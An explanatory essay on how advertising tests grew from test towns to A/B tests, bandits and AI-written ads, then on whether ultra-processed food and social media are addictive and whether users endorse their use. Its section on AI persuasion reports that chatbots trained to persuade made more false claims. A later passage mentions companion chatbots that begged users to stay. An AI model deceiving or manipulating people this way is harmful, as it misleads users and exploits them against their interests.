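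When a product was sold in shops, Hopkins first tried the campaign in four or five towns. He tested more than fifty plans for one food company in five years, and the best cut the cost of selling by 75%. Hopkins made his living in advertising and was describing his successes, so these results probably overstate the usual gain. Others also collected coupon data. According to *The History of Copytesting*, a 1930 book by Harold Rudolph drew on four million inquiries from magazine readers.

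Direct mail allowed more comparisons at once. Hopkins describes a magazine publisher who might try 25 letters on 1,000 people each before mailing the winner to five million. With samples that small, the publisher could reliably detect only large differences. If 2% of people answer an average letter, 1,000 copies bring in about 20 replies. Even if all 25 letters were equally good, the top one would get about 29 by luck alone.

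In *Ogilvy on Advertising*, David Ogilvy describes split-run tests, in which half the copies of a newspaper carried an ad with one headline and half carried the same ad with another, so that similar readers saw each. Both versions offered a free sample, and the better headline was the one that drew more requests. This was essentially an A/B test on paper, limited to two headlines at a time.

Radio and television had no coupons to cut out, so advertisers went back to comparing cities. The trade magazine *Sponsor* (1951) reported that these tests usually lasted three to six months. Researchers thought that was too short, because people might buy a product once and never again. A rival who heard about the test could also ruin it by flooding the city with coupons.

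Audience ratings arrived faster, but they measured viewing rather than persuasion. At first, households mailed in film each week from a recording device on their television set. Nielsen's *Our History* dates the company's overnight data to 1971 and its daily national ratings to 1973.

Finding out whether a commercial sold anything remained slow. Haley and Baldinger's *The ARF Copy Research Validity Project* describes an industry attempt to learn whether interviews could predict which of two commercials would sell more. A complete experiment would have cost about $2 billion, so the organizers instead looked for ten pairs of commercials with at least six months of sales data each. By 1989 they had found five. The better commercial in each pair sold 8–41% more, but the organizers had picked only pairs that clearly differed. Asking viewers which brand they remembered seeing identified the better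 seller 87% of the time, which is encouraging, though the sample was very small.

### From two headlines to millions of advertisements

Websites made A/B tests fast and cheap. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Facebook and Booking.com each ran more than 10,000 experiments a year. Only 10–20% of experiments at Google and Bing, Microsoft's search engine, had positive results. Across Microsoft as a whole, about a third of changes helped, a third made no difference and a third did harm.

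Experts were poor at predicting which changes would work. In 2012, a Microsoft employee suggested a new way to display ad headlines on Bing. Managers gave the idea low priority, and more than six months passed before an engineer tested it. The change raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States. Such successes are rare, perhaps 1 in 500 experiments at Bing, according to Kohavi's *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*.

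Large audiences also let companies detect much smaller gains. By a standard formula, a company needs about 80,000 people for each version it tests to detect a 10% improvement in a 2% click rate, and about 8 million to detect a 1% improvement. Kohavi and Thomke describe a Bing test of barely visible changes to text colours. The result looked implausibly good, so Microsoft repeated the test on 32 million users and confirmed a gain worth more than $10 million a year.

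An A/B test usually splits visitors evenly until it ends, so many of them see the worse version. A bandit algorithm, named after the slot machine, shifts visitors toward the better options while it is still learning. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) tested a bandit algorithm that also learns which articles suit which users. The algorithm estimates each article's click rate for the user, adds a margin for uncertainty and shows the article with the highest total.

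Suppose 1,000 similar users have seen article A and 5% clicked, while only 50 have seen article B and 4% clicked. The algorithm scores each article by adding two standard errors to its click rate. A scores 6.4% and B scores 9.5%, so the algorithm shows B. If B's click rate is still 4% after 1,000 views, its score falls to 5.2% and the algorithm shows A instead.

On records of over 33 million events from Yahoo's front page, a personalized algorithm earned 12.5% more clicks than a bandit algorithm that treated all users alike. But it had few articles to choose from. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) reports that human editors refreshed the pool every hour, and *The Use of Bandit Algorithms in Intelligent Interactive Recommender Systems* (2021) reports that it held no more than 50 articles.

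Advertising systems now choose from far more advertisements than they used to. Meta (2024) describes a system that narrows tens of millions of advertisements to a few thousand for each person, from which larger models make the final selection. The table compares this system with the earlier methods.

| Method | Options compared | Time to an answer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test towns, 1920s | One plan in 4 or 5 towns | Up to about three months | $3,000–5,000 |
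| Direct mail, 1920s | 25 letters | As long as replies took | Printing and posting 25,000 letters |
| Split-run print | 2 headlines | As long as replies took | Advertising space and free samples |
| Television sales tests, 1980s | 2 commercials | Six months to a year | Very high |
| A/B tests at Bing, 2010s | About 300 variants a week | One or two weeks | Almost nothing per extra test |
| Yahoo's bandit, 2009 | Up to 50 articles | Continuous updating | Some views spent on weaker articles |
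| Meta's ad selection, 2024 | Tens of millions of advertisements | Almost instant | Specialized chips, shared by all advertisers |

The weekly figure for Bing comes from Kohavi's *Lessons from Running A/B/n Tests for 12 years*.

### The arithmetic of selection

Testing more variants helps, but each increase helps less than the one before. Suppose the quality of random variants follows a bell curve. The best of a batch will then lie, on average, this far above the mean:

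| Variants tested | Best variant (standard deviations above average) | Gain from testing ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | – |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.61 |

If variants' click rates follow a bell curve with an average of 2% and a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, the best of 10 variants gets about 2.3%, the best of 100 about 2.5% and the best of 10,000 about 2.8%. Testing more variants helps less and less because higher click rates quickly become rarer. About 1 variant in 160 is more than 2.5 standard deviations above average, but only about 1 in 17,000 is more than 3.85 above.

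These figures also require perfect measurement. If random errors are as large as the real differences between variants, the top scorer among 100 will really be about 1.8 standard deviations above average rather than 2.5, because part of its score was luck.

Testing in repeated rounds avoids this limit because each round starts from the last winner, which is also how animal breeders produce extreme animals. Suppose a company tests 10 variants, keeps the best, writes 10 variations on it and repeats this for ten rounds. If the variations in each round differ from one another half as much as the original variants did, each round adds about 0.77 standard deviations. After ten rounds and 100 variants, the winner is 7.7 standard deviations above the original average, compared with 2.5 for testing 100 at once. A company drawing variants at random would need about 150 trillion of them to expect one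 that good.

Further rounds of testing stop helping when new variants no longer differ in useful ways, or when people's response peaks, as it does for sugar in drinks. A measure can also stop tracking what the company wants once the company optimizes it, a tendency called Goodhart's law. Kohavi and Thomke give an example from Bing, where worse search results would raise revenue by making people search more often and click on more advertisements, until they left for another search engine. Bing's managers therefore chose to reward fewer searches per task and more tasks per user.

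### Language models that write the variants

Until recently, people had to write every variant. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta automated that step too. Advertisers had often tried several texts with the same picture and audience, so the researchers could tell which text had earned more clicks. They used these pairs to train a reward model to predict how well a text would do. They then trained a language model called AdLlama to write texts that the reward model scored highly, with penalties for length and for straying too far from the original model.

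In a ten-week test with 34,849 American advertisers in 2024, those given AdLlama got a click rate 6.7% higher than those given an older model, which Meta had trained only to imitate good advertisements. At a click rate of 2%, that would mean about 13 extra clicks per 10,000 views. If the models were equally effective, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Advertisers given AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations, so some of the gain may have come from having more texts to choose from. The researchers, who all worked at Meta, measured clicks because purchases were too rare to give a clear signal, so the test can't show whether people bought more.

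Chatbots can also respond to a person's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 people discussed 707 political issues with 19 AI models. Training the models to persuade increased their effect by as much as 51%, which would turn a 6-point shift in opinion on a 100-point scale into a shift of about 9 points. Changing their instructions increased the effect by as much as 27%. Both methods increased persuasion more than tailoring arguments to the individual or using a larger model.

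In one form of the training, a second model scored several possible replies at each turn, and the chatbot sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This is the same best-of-many search, repeated within a single conversation. The more persuasive models worked mainly by supplying a lot of information, but they also made more false claims. Choosing replies only for their persuasive effect doesn't favor true ones when false ones work as well. However, the participants had agreed to take part in a study, while people elsewhere can close the window.

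*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four models agreed to argue their assigned side in every conversation of an August 2025 trial. The trial compared them with short videos of human advocates, which can't respond to viewers. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a warning that persuasion scores aren't comparable when one format is more interactive than the other. The comparison is fairer when both sides use text conversations, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the models beat even expert human persuaders in that format.

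### Does advertising breed its audience?

In *I Am a Fake Loop* (2018), the philosopher Yogi Hale Hendlin argues that advertising is a form of artificial selection. Advertisements mimic signs that trigger human instincts, such as those of status or good food. Mimicry in nature requires no intention to deceive, and Hendlin thinks much the same is true of marketing. Companies keep whatever raises profit, and marketers may not understand which instincts they are exploiting. They may even believe their own messages. Hendlin concludes that selecting for profit alone also makes people more impulsive and less able to reflect.

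Kohavi stresses that an experiment shows which version performed better but not why. Advertisers and the engineers of social media feeds can therefore exploit a drive without knowing that it exists.

The second part of the argument applies the biology too loosely. Advertisers choose which advertisements to run again, but they don't choose which people have children. People's habits can change in response, as when Twitter users learned to post what earned likes, but that is learning within a lifetime rather than evolution. The argument also assumes that advertisements strongly influence people, which experiments give reason to doubt.

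### How much do advertisements change?

The economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis tested search advertising at eBay. When the company stopped paying for advertisements on searches that included its own name, nearly all the people who would have clicked them arrived through the free links instead. Advertisements on other searches attracted some new and occasional customers but had little effect on regular ones, who accounted for most of the advertising cost.

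Television advertising also appears to have little effect. Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman estimated how much it raised sales of 288 brands of packaged goods. For the median brand, doubling the advertising would raise sales by only about 1%. More than 80% of brands lost money on the last dollar they spent on advertising. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 experiments on political advertisements during the 2016 American presidential campaign and found small effects whatever the message, sponsor or audience.

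The eBay result also casts doubt on clicks as a measure of persuasion, because many of the people who clicked were already on their way to the site. A personalized system can raise its click rate by finding people who were about to buy anyway, without changing anyone's mind. Some of the progress from coupons to Meta's advertising system is therefore in matching advertisements to people.

Small effects can be worth a lot to a company. Suppose an advertisement raises the chance that a viewer buys a snack each week from 10% to 10.1%. If 50 million people see it every week, the company sells 2.6 million extra snacks a year, but the average viewer buys only one extra snack every 19 years. If 200 different advertisements each had that effect on the same person, they would add about ten snacks a year. The real total would probably be lower, because advertisements compete for the same purchases and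 people respond less as they see more of them.

Improvements to a product add up more reliably than separate advertisements, because each user gets all the changes the company has kept. Kohavi and Thomke report that Bing found dozens of revenue-raising changes a month, which together increased revenue per search by 10–25% a year. At thirty changes a month, each would have needed to add only about 0.03–0.06%. At 20% a year, revenue per search would grow about two and a half times in five years, though hardly any user would notice any one change.

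## Are these products addictive, and do they cause harm?

About 14% of adults report eating in ways that would count as an addiction if food were a drug. Researchers disagree over whether that makes food addictive, and a careful study found no drug-like surge of dopamine after a milkshake. The case for calling social media addictive is weaker for most users, and people who give up Facebook or Instagram feel only slightly better on average. But a product can exploit a drive without causing a disorder, and it can seriously harm a few people even when its average effect is small.

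### What counts as addiction?

Psychiatrists diagnose addiction from a pattern of behaviour and its consequences. The American diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, lists eleven symptoms of a substance use disorder, including taking more than intended, failing to cut down, craving, continuing despite harm, tolerance (needing more for the same effect) and withdrawal (feeling unwell without it). A diagnosis requires at least two symptoms within a year, along with significant distress or impairment.

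Heavy use alone doesn't meet this standard. Someone who plays video games for four hours every evening, but sleeps well, keeps up with work and can stop for a week before an exam, has no disorder. Someone who gambles once a month may have one if they lose the rent each time and can't stop. Tolerance and withdrawal aren't enough by themselves either. Patients who take opioid painkillers as prescribed often develop both, and under the manual's criteria neither counts toward a diagnosis in that case.

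### Measuring food addiction

The psychologist Ashley Gearhardt created the Yale Food Addiction Scale, a questionnaire that applies the drug criteria to sweets, salty snacks and similar foods. The original version used 25 questions to cover the seven symptoms in the previous edition of the manual. According to *Food Addiction in the Light of DSM-5*, a person needed three of the seven, plus distress or impairment, to qualify, and 5–10% of people in non-clinical samples did. The current version requires two of eleven symptoms. The eleven include the original seven, so the new standard is easier to meet.

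*Social, clinical, and policy implications of ultra-processed food addiction* (Gearhardt, 2023) gives pooled figures on food addiction from 281 studies in 36 countries. HealthDay's *12.4 percent of older adults have ultraprocessed food addiction* (2025) reports on a survey of 2,038 older Americans. *On the prevalence of food addiction in persons with bulimia nervosa* (Meule, 2024) corrects a meta-analysis that had put the prevalence below 50%.

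| Group | Share who meet the scale's criteria |
|---|---|
| Adults | 14% |
| Children | 12% |
| Americans aged 50 to 80 | 12.4% |
| People with obesity having weight-loss surgery | 32% |
| People with binge eating disorder | More than 50% |
| People with bulimia | More than 80% |

The figure for children is the least certain. *Ultra-Processed Foods in Early Life* calls such estimates provisional, because researchers developed the scale for adults and still debate how well it works in children.

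Michigan Medicine's *Many older adults show signs of ultra-processed food addiction* reports that 21% of American women in their 50s and early 60s met the criteria for this addiction, compared with 12% of those aged 65 to 80. The gap could exist because the younger group grew up as ultra-processed food was spreading, or because people report fewer symptoms as they age. A single survey can't separate the two explanations.

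### The dispute over food

Gearhardt points out that the adult figure is close to those for alcohol (14%) and tobacco (18%). People who meet the criteria mostly name foods rich in refined carbohydrate and fat. Few natural foods contain much of both. An apple has about 36 calories from carbohydrate for each calorie from fat, and salmon has no carbohydrate, but a chocolate bar has nearly equal calories from each. Almonds are fatty, but their cell walls trap much of the fat even after chewing, so it reaches the gut slowly.

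Critics reply that nobody has found an addictive chemical in food comparable to nicotine or alcohol. Gearhardt answers that an addictive chemical alone doesn't make a product addictive, because the dose and speed of delivery also matter. Aubergines, for example, contain nicotine, but nobody gets addicted to them.

Neither the DSM nor the International Classification of Diseases recognizes food addiction. *Now is the time to recognize and respond to addiction* argues that this holds food to a higher standard than other substances. The DSM lists caffeine use disorder as a condition for further study based on nine small studies, while food addiction has nearly 300. But most of the food addiction studies use the same questionnaire, and if it measures something other than addiction, more such studies won't correct the error.

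*The concept of "food addiction" helps inform the understanding of overeating* (2021), the "no" side of a published debate, gives reasons to suspect that people can meet the criteria for food addiction without being addicted to food. Losing weight on purpose can produce behaviour that looks like addiction, and a heavy person has to eat a lot to stay the same weight. Many people with anorexia also meet the criteria, although they eat very little. They may be reporting hunger, or a fear of losing control, rather than the effect of any particular food.

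Dieting can produce the same symptoms used to identify food addiction, which is a serious problem. The most common symptom is wanting to cut down or failing to, and almost everyone with obesity in these studies reports it. A dieter who has failed before, craves chocolate because they are hungry and feels miserable about it has two symptoms and distress, which can be enough to qualify as food addiction on the current scale. *Abstinence-based treatment of comorbid eating disorders and ultra-processed food addiction* notes that, for this reason, many eating-disorder specialists see addiction-like eating as a result of dieting.

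Dieting is unlikely to explain everything. Binge-type eating disorders affect about 1% of people, so most of the 14% don't have one, and hungry people could satisfy their hunger with potatoes or lentils. In their joint statement, also titled *The concept of "food addiction" helps inform the understanding of overeating*, the two sides of the debate agree that addictive-like eating exists, shares some mechanisms with drug addiction and isn't the same as obesity. They also agree that the food industry contributes to it. They still disagree, mainly about whether the food causes the behaviour in the way a drug does.

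### A milkshake in the scanner

One popular answer is that ultra-processed food floods the brain with dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning and motivation. Darcey, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable*, using the same kind of brain scan that researchers use to study addictive drugs. The team included Kevin Hall, who ran the ultra-processed feeding trials.

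The scan uses a radioactive tracer that attaches to dopamine receptors in the striatum, a region deep in the brain. Dopamine competes for the same receptors, so a rise in dopamine leaves less tracer attached. Fifty healthy adults ate a standard diet for about a week, fasted overnight and had a first scan. They then drank a 418-calorie vanilla milkshake, and a second scan began 30 minutes after they started drinking.

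The average amount of tracer attached did not change detectably. Stimulant drugs typically lower it by 10–20% and nicotine by about 5%. Darcey and colleagues suggest that the milkshake may have had an effect close to nicotine's, too small to detect reliably with the scan. Two scans of one person under identical conditions differ by about 6%, so a 5% fall would be hard to detect in an individual. But averaging over 50 people should reduce that variation to about 1%. An average fall of 5% would probably have been detectable unless responses to the milkshake varied much more than repeat scans do.

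Smaller studies had found a rise in dopamine after food, including a pilot study by Carnell, Steele and colleagues (2023), *Milkshake Acutely Stimulates Dopamine Release in Ventral and Dorsal Striatum*. Darcey and colleagues think these earlier results may have been false positives, since the studies had far fewer participants. The timing of the scans could also explain the different results. In one study of ten people who sipped milkshake inside the scanner, dopamine rose quickly in response to the taste and again later. A scan that starts half an hour after the first sip would miss the quick rise.

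The experiment also left out much of what makes people crave food. The milkshake was new to the participants, so they couldn't look forward to it from past experience, and the researchers excluded anyone with a history of addiction or disordered eating. Avena, Gold and Gearhardt (2025), in *Missed signals*, reply that this kind of imaging may miss what makes ultra-processed food addictive. AuntMinnie's *What's your brain like on a vanilla milkshake?* quotes a similar caveat from Darcey and colleagues' own paper, that the result casts doubt on the proposed mechanism but doesn't imply the food isn't addictive.

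People whose dopamine appeared to rise rated the milkshake's pleasantness at 73 out of 100, compared with 48 for the others. People with a larger response in parts of the striatum later ate more chocolate chip cookies at a buffet. But these comparisons were exploratory and covered many brain regions, and across the whole group, pleasantness was not significantly related to dopamine.

### Brain studies from 2026

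A different theory is that repeated exposure makes people want a food more without making them like it more. This would fit the feeding trials, where people ate more ultra-processed food but rated it about as pleasant as the alternative. *Ultraprocessed Food Intake, Striatal Response to Food Cues, and Adiposity Gain* (Alves, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 46 children of healthy weight, aged 7 to 10. The children saw photographs of foods such as cookies and French fries, alternating with photographs of objects such as pencils and benches.

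In children who got more of their calories from ultra-processed food, the upper part of the striatum responded more strongly to pictures of food. Children with stronger responses also gained more body fat over the following year. A child one standard deviation above average in brain response gained about 0.44 standard deviations more body fat. But the study can't show whether the food sensitized the children's brains or whether children who were already more responsive to food asked for more snacks. The link between diet and brain response was also no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for added sugar.

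Leslie, Rego and Ahrens (2026) avoided that problem by assigning the diets. People aged 18 to 25 ate a diet that was 81% ultra-processed for two weeks and a diet with no ultra-processed food for another two weeks, in random order. Across the whole group, the two diets did not differ in how they changed the brain's response to a milkshake. In participants under 22, the response in one brain region involved in judging rewards fell after the ultra-processed diet and rose after the other. The comparison by age was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

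Like the study of children's brain responses, studies of brain structure have difficulty separating the effects of diet from other causes. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Ultra-processed foods tied to brain differences in young children* (2026) reports that a 10% higher intake of these foods in early childhood was associated with about 2% less volume in five deep brain regions at age 6, but found no measured difference in thinking skills. The study followed 144 mothers and children, and families that eat differently may differ in other ways. *The Gut–brain–adipose Axis in Ultra-processed Food and Obesity* describes brain differences among more than 30,000 British adults and adds that obesity itself can cause such changes. Of these four studies, only the one by Leslie and colleagues assigned diets at random. It found no overall effect, though each diet lasted just two weeks.

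### Why gaming and sex are in different categories

The World Health Organization's current classification of diseases, ICD-11, lists gaming disorder alongside gambling under disorders due to addictive behaviours. Under the criteria in *Alcohol and Substance Use Disorders Diagnostic Criteria Changes and Innovations in ICD-11*, the person has lost control over gaming, puts it increasingly ahead of other activities and continues despite the harm. The pattern must cause marked distress or impairment, usually for at least a year. Tolerance isn't required, since enthusiastic players can want longer sessions without being ill.

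Supporters of the gaming disorder category stress that people around the world were already seeking treatment. *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11* argues that an addiction framework also encourages prevention outside the health system. However, ACS's *Gaming disorder now official* reports that more than 30 researchers called the category's scientific basis weak. Experts remain split roughly in half, according to the University of Jyväskylä's *Five-step Guide for Media and Journalists Who Write about Gaming Disorder*.

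Compulsive sexual behaviour, which can include watching pornography, has similar criteria but is classed as an impulse-control disorder. The organization chose this more cautious classification because it was unclear whether the condition develops and persists in the same way as a drug or gambling addiction. The usual distinction, according to *How much online pornography is too much?*, is that an impulse-control disorder mainly involves failing to resist an urge, while in a behavioural addiction the person starts for the reward but increasingly repeats the behaviour to relieve distress. The boundary is not firm. American psychiatrists classed gambling as an impulse-control disorder until 2013, when they moved it to the addictions.

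Severity is just as hard to judge. *What is a mental disorder?* compares two people who compulsively watch pornography, one only at home and the other also at work, where they risk losing their job. It treats the first as an uncertain case of disorder and the second as a more likely one.

### Feeling addicted to pornography

People's own judgment of whether they are addicted is unreliable, because it depends partly on their morals. In a representative survey of 2,075 American internet users, the psychologist Joshua Grubbs and colleagues found that 11% of men and 3% of women agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted to pornography. People who watched more were more likely to agree, but so were people who thought watching was wrong.

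Grubbs and colleagues had earlier found, in two groups of students, that religious students felt more addicted to pornography than others did, even after adjusting for how much they watched. Moral disapproval explained the link between religiousness and feeling addicted. Among students who watched any pornography, the religious ones did not watch more. So two people with the same habit can differ in whether they call it an addiction because one of them feels guilty about it.

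The ICD-11 rules out a diagnosis when the distress comes entirely from moral disapproval. A guilty viewer's distress and wish to stop are real, but neither shows a loss of control. A similar bias could affect the food scale, which also relies on self-report. Someone ashamed of eating biscuits may describe an ordinary appetite as a craving they can't control.

### The argument about teenagers and screens

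Few researchers say that most people who use social media are addicted to it. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, who thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who can't stop despite serious impairment, but not for the vast majority. The larger dispute is over whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, whether or not their use is called addiction.

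The American psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt think smartphones and social media harm teenagers. In US government surveys, the share of high-school girls who felt persistently sad or hopeless rose from 36% in 2011 to 57% in 2021, and smartphones became common among teenagers early in that period. In their view, phones took time from sleep and from friends, and social media hurt girls most because it led them to constantly compare themselves with others. Haidt adds that a teenager who quits social media alone misses what her friends are saying, although all of them might be better off if they quit together.

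Candice Odgers, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, psychologists who study young people and technology, consider the evidence far too weak for that conclusion. Odgers argues that teenagers who are already struggling use social media more or differently, and that many other things changed in the same years. In 2019, Orben and Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, and that its association with well-being was only slightly more negative than that of regularly eating potatoes.

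Twenge and Haidt objected that this average mixed television with social media and boys with girls. For girls and social media alone, they found correlations of around 0.15 to 0.20. Even a correlation of 0.20 explains only 4% of the variation. But if 15% of girls are depressed overall, it can imply a sizeable difference in risk between girls whose social media use is one standard deviation above average and those one standard deviation below.

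| Correlation between use and depression | Variation explained | Depressed among heavy users | Depressed among light users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.4% | 16.5% | 13.5% |
| 0.20 | 4% | 20% | 10% |

With the higher correlation, heavy users are about twice as likely to be depressed. The dispute is partly over which correlation to use and partly over whether a given correlation counts as small. Neither correlation shows what causes what. Orben, Przybylski and colleagues later followed more than 17,000 young people in Britain. They found that heavier use at certain ages, such as 11 to 13 for girls, predicted lower life satisfaction a year later, but lower life satisfaction also predicted heavier use.

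Facebook's early history offers a better test of whether social media causes harm. The site opened to American colleges gradually between 2004 and 2006, so the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin could compare students at colleges that had it with students at colleges that didn't yet have it. Its arrival worsened mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. This design measures effects on a whole community, which Haidt considers essential. But Facebook then had neither a like button nor a ranked feed, so those features can't explain the harm, and the result may not apply to today's apps. Matti Vuorre and Przybylski, however, found no sign that well-being fell as Facebook spread through 72 countries.

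### What happens when people quit?

Experimenters can also pay people to stop using a product. Before the 2018 American midterm elections, Hunt Allcott and colleagues assigned some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. In a much larger study with Meta before the 2020 election, one group deactivated for six weeks and the comparison group for only the first week.

| Experiment | Participants | Improvement in well-being or mood (standard deviations) |
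|---|---|---|
| Facebook, four weeks, 2018 | Nearly 1,700 | 0.09 |
| Facebook, six weeks, 2020 | 19,857 | 0.060 |
| Instagram, six weeks, 2020 | 15,585 | 0.041 |

An improvement of 0.06 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. In the 2020 study, the Instagram effect seemed to come mostly from women under 25, which fits Haidt's concern about girls, although the participants were adults. In 2024 the psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments on social media and found an average effect close to zero. Haidt and his research partner Zach Rausch replied that many of the experiments lasted only a day or a few days, when people may feel worse because they miss the app. They said the longer experiments generally found benefits.

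According to court filings that became public in November 2025, Meta researchers worked with the ratings company Nielsen in 2020 to study people who gave up Facebook for a week. These people reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. Meta ended the project. The filings say that staff blamed the negative findings on media coverage of the company, while some of its researchers privately defended the findings. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed.

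The objection about media coverage is reasonable, and it applies to the academic experiments too. Participants know they have quit, and anyone who has read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better. But Meta could have tested that explanation, for example by asking people beforehand what they expected. Its decision to stop is better evidence of how it treats unwelcome results than of how much harm Facebook does.

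Age limits could show what happens when a whole group of friends leaves at once, which experiments on scattered individuals can't. In December 2025, Australia began requiring platforms to keep out under-16s. According to the first official figure, about 4.7 million accounts were removed or restricted within weeks. That figure measures compliance, not well-being, and it isn't a count of teenagers, since one teenager can have several accounts. School phone bans also restrict whole groups, but only during the school day. A study of 30 English schools found that pupils at schools with strict rules used their phones less during the school day, but not less overall, and had no better mental well-being. Techdirt objects that broad bans harm young people whom social media helps, including some with disabilities.

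### Exploitation without a disorder

Companies may be exploiting their users even if most of them aren't addicted. In the Dutch feeding trial, nearly everyone ate more when the food's texture let them eat quickly, though far fewer people would meet the criteria for addiction. Companion chatbots that sent messages begging users to stay kept people talking longer without making them ill. The harm to each person may be a few minutes or a few hundred calories a day, too little to need psychiatric treatment.

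A small average effect can also hide serious harm to a few users. Suppose an app lowers the well-being of 50 users in 1,000 by a full standard deviation, enough to take a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 16th, and doesn't affect anyone else. The average falls by 0.05 standard deviations. It would fall by the same amount if every user's well-being dropped by 0.05 standard deviations, a change hardly anyone would notice.

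Researchers have to measure the same people many times to tell these cases apart. Patti Valkenburg and colleagues asked 387 Dutch teenagers about their social media use and self-esteem six times a day for three weeks. For 88% of them, use had little or no association with self-esteem. Use was associated with higher self-esteem in 4% and lower self-esteem in 8%. These individual associations were modest and may not be causal, but a single average would have hidden the differences between teenagers.

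Nesi argues that reserving the word "addiction" for people who can't stop makes it easier to hold companies responsible, because it directs attention to identifiable harm and the design features that cause it. Companies are well placed to look for that harm because they already record how each person uses their products, but they won't find it with A/B tests that compare only averages.

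## Do people endorse what they consume?

Most users of a product aren't addicted to it, but many say they use it more than they would like. In one experiment, economists attributed about a third of social media use to self-control problems. In another, 60% of students who used TikTok preferred that all participants at their college, including themselves, leave it for a month. These results suggest that people keep their values even when a product leads them to act against them. But many users are content, and a wish to use less can come from shame or from what friends are doing.

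### Wanting and wanting to want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described this kind of conflict in 1971. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, he distinguished a first-order desire, which is a desire to do something, from a second-order desire, which is a desire about one's own desires. His example is an unwilling addict, who wants the drug but also wants not to want it. The craving is stronger, so he takes the drug on purpose but against his own will.

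A willing addict has the same craving and is delighted with it. A wanton, in Frankfurt's term, also has the craving but never considers whether to want it. A company's record of someone watching videos until two in the morning would look the same whether the viewer hated the habit, loved it or had never thought about it.

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, contrasts desiring something with valuing it. A squash player losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet, though he sees nothing good in doing so. More often, people see some good in what they want, but want it more strongly than they value it. The second case seems to describe most snacking and scrolling better.

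### Paying to use a phone less

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song looked for such conflicts in what people did as well as what they said. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also set daily limits, which took effect the next day and which they usually could not override on the spot. Someone with perfect self-control would not need such limits.

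Although nobody paid them to, 78% of participants set binding limits on their use and kept using them into the final weeks. Access to the limit-setting tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, or about 55 cents for each hour of use it removed.

A separate random draw decided who would earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These people used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the comparison group, a 39% reduction. Using the apps less also weakened the habit, since they still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

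Habit also magnifies lapses of self-control, since an extra half hour today makes people want more tomorrow. Allcott and colleagues included this effect in a model and estimated that without self-control problems, people would use the apps 48 minutes (31%) less per day. The estimate depends on assumptions such as how quickly habits fade. The participants also volunteered early in the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting limits to match their stated ideal. Merely offering the limit-setting tool would probably have had less effect.

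Participants varied widely around this average. In Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's 2026 policy brief, also titled *Digital addiction*, self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. When first surveyed, about 40% wanted to cut their phone use by more than a fifth, while about 42% wanted no change. Most thought their phone made their life better, and 19% thought it made their life worse.

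People can overuse a product and still gain from it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs American social media users roughly $20 billion a year in total. They also cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year to these users. But such estimates usually assume that everyone else stays on the platform.

### Wanting everyone to leave

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, dropped that assumption. They asked American college students to value three ways of leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The table shows the average answers of 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

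| Who leaves | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| The student, when the researchers have asked other participants at the college to leave too | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| All participants at the college, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The payment users want for leaving a platform by themselves includes compensation for being left out. If TikTok users would pay $24 for everyone to leave but want $55 to leave by themselves, being the only one without it must cost them $79 on average. For Instagram, the figure is $53.

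Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. It can arise without weak self-control, because each student may be choosing sensibly given what the others do. Among Instagram users who would prefer a world without the app, 76% said they stayed for fear of missing out and only 11% mentioned addiction. For TikTok the figures were 40% and 33%. Many of these students are therefore unlike Frankfurt's unwilling addict, because they could endorse their decision to stay and object only to the situation that makes it sensible.

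A company can still profit from that situation, because making life worse for people without its product also keeps customers. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of the green bubbles that mark Android users' messages on iPhones.

Students put a positive value on map apps even when everyone would lose them, so a general dislike of technology doesn't explain the result. But only about half the invited users were willing to join the study, and those who refused seemed to like Instagram more. The mass departure also never took place, because it required two-thirds of the students at a university to sign up. Participants in the Instagram study had put the chance of that at about 45%.

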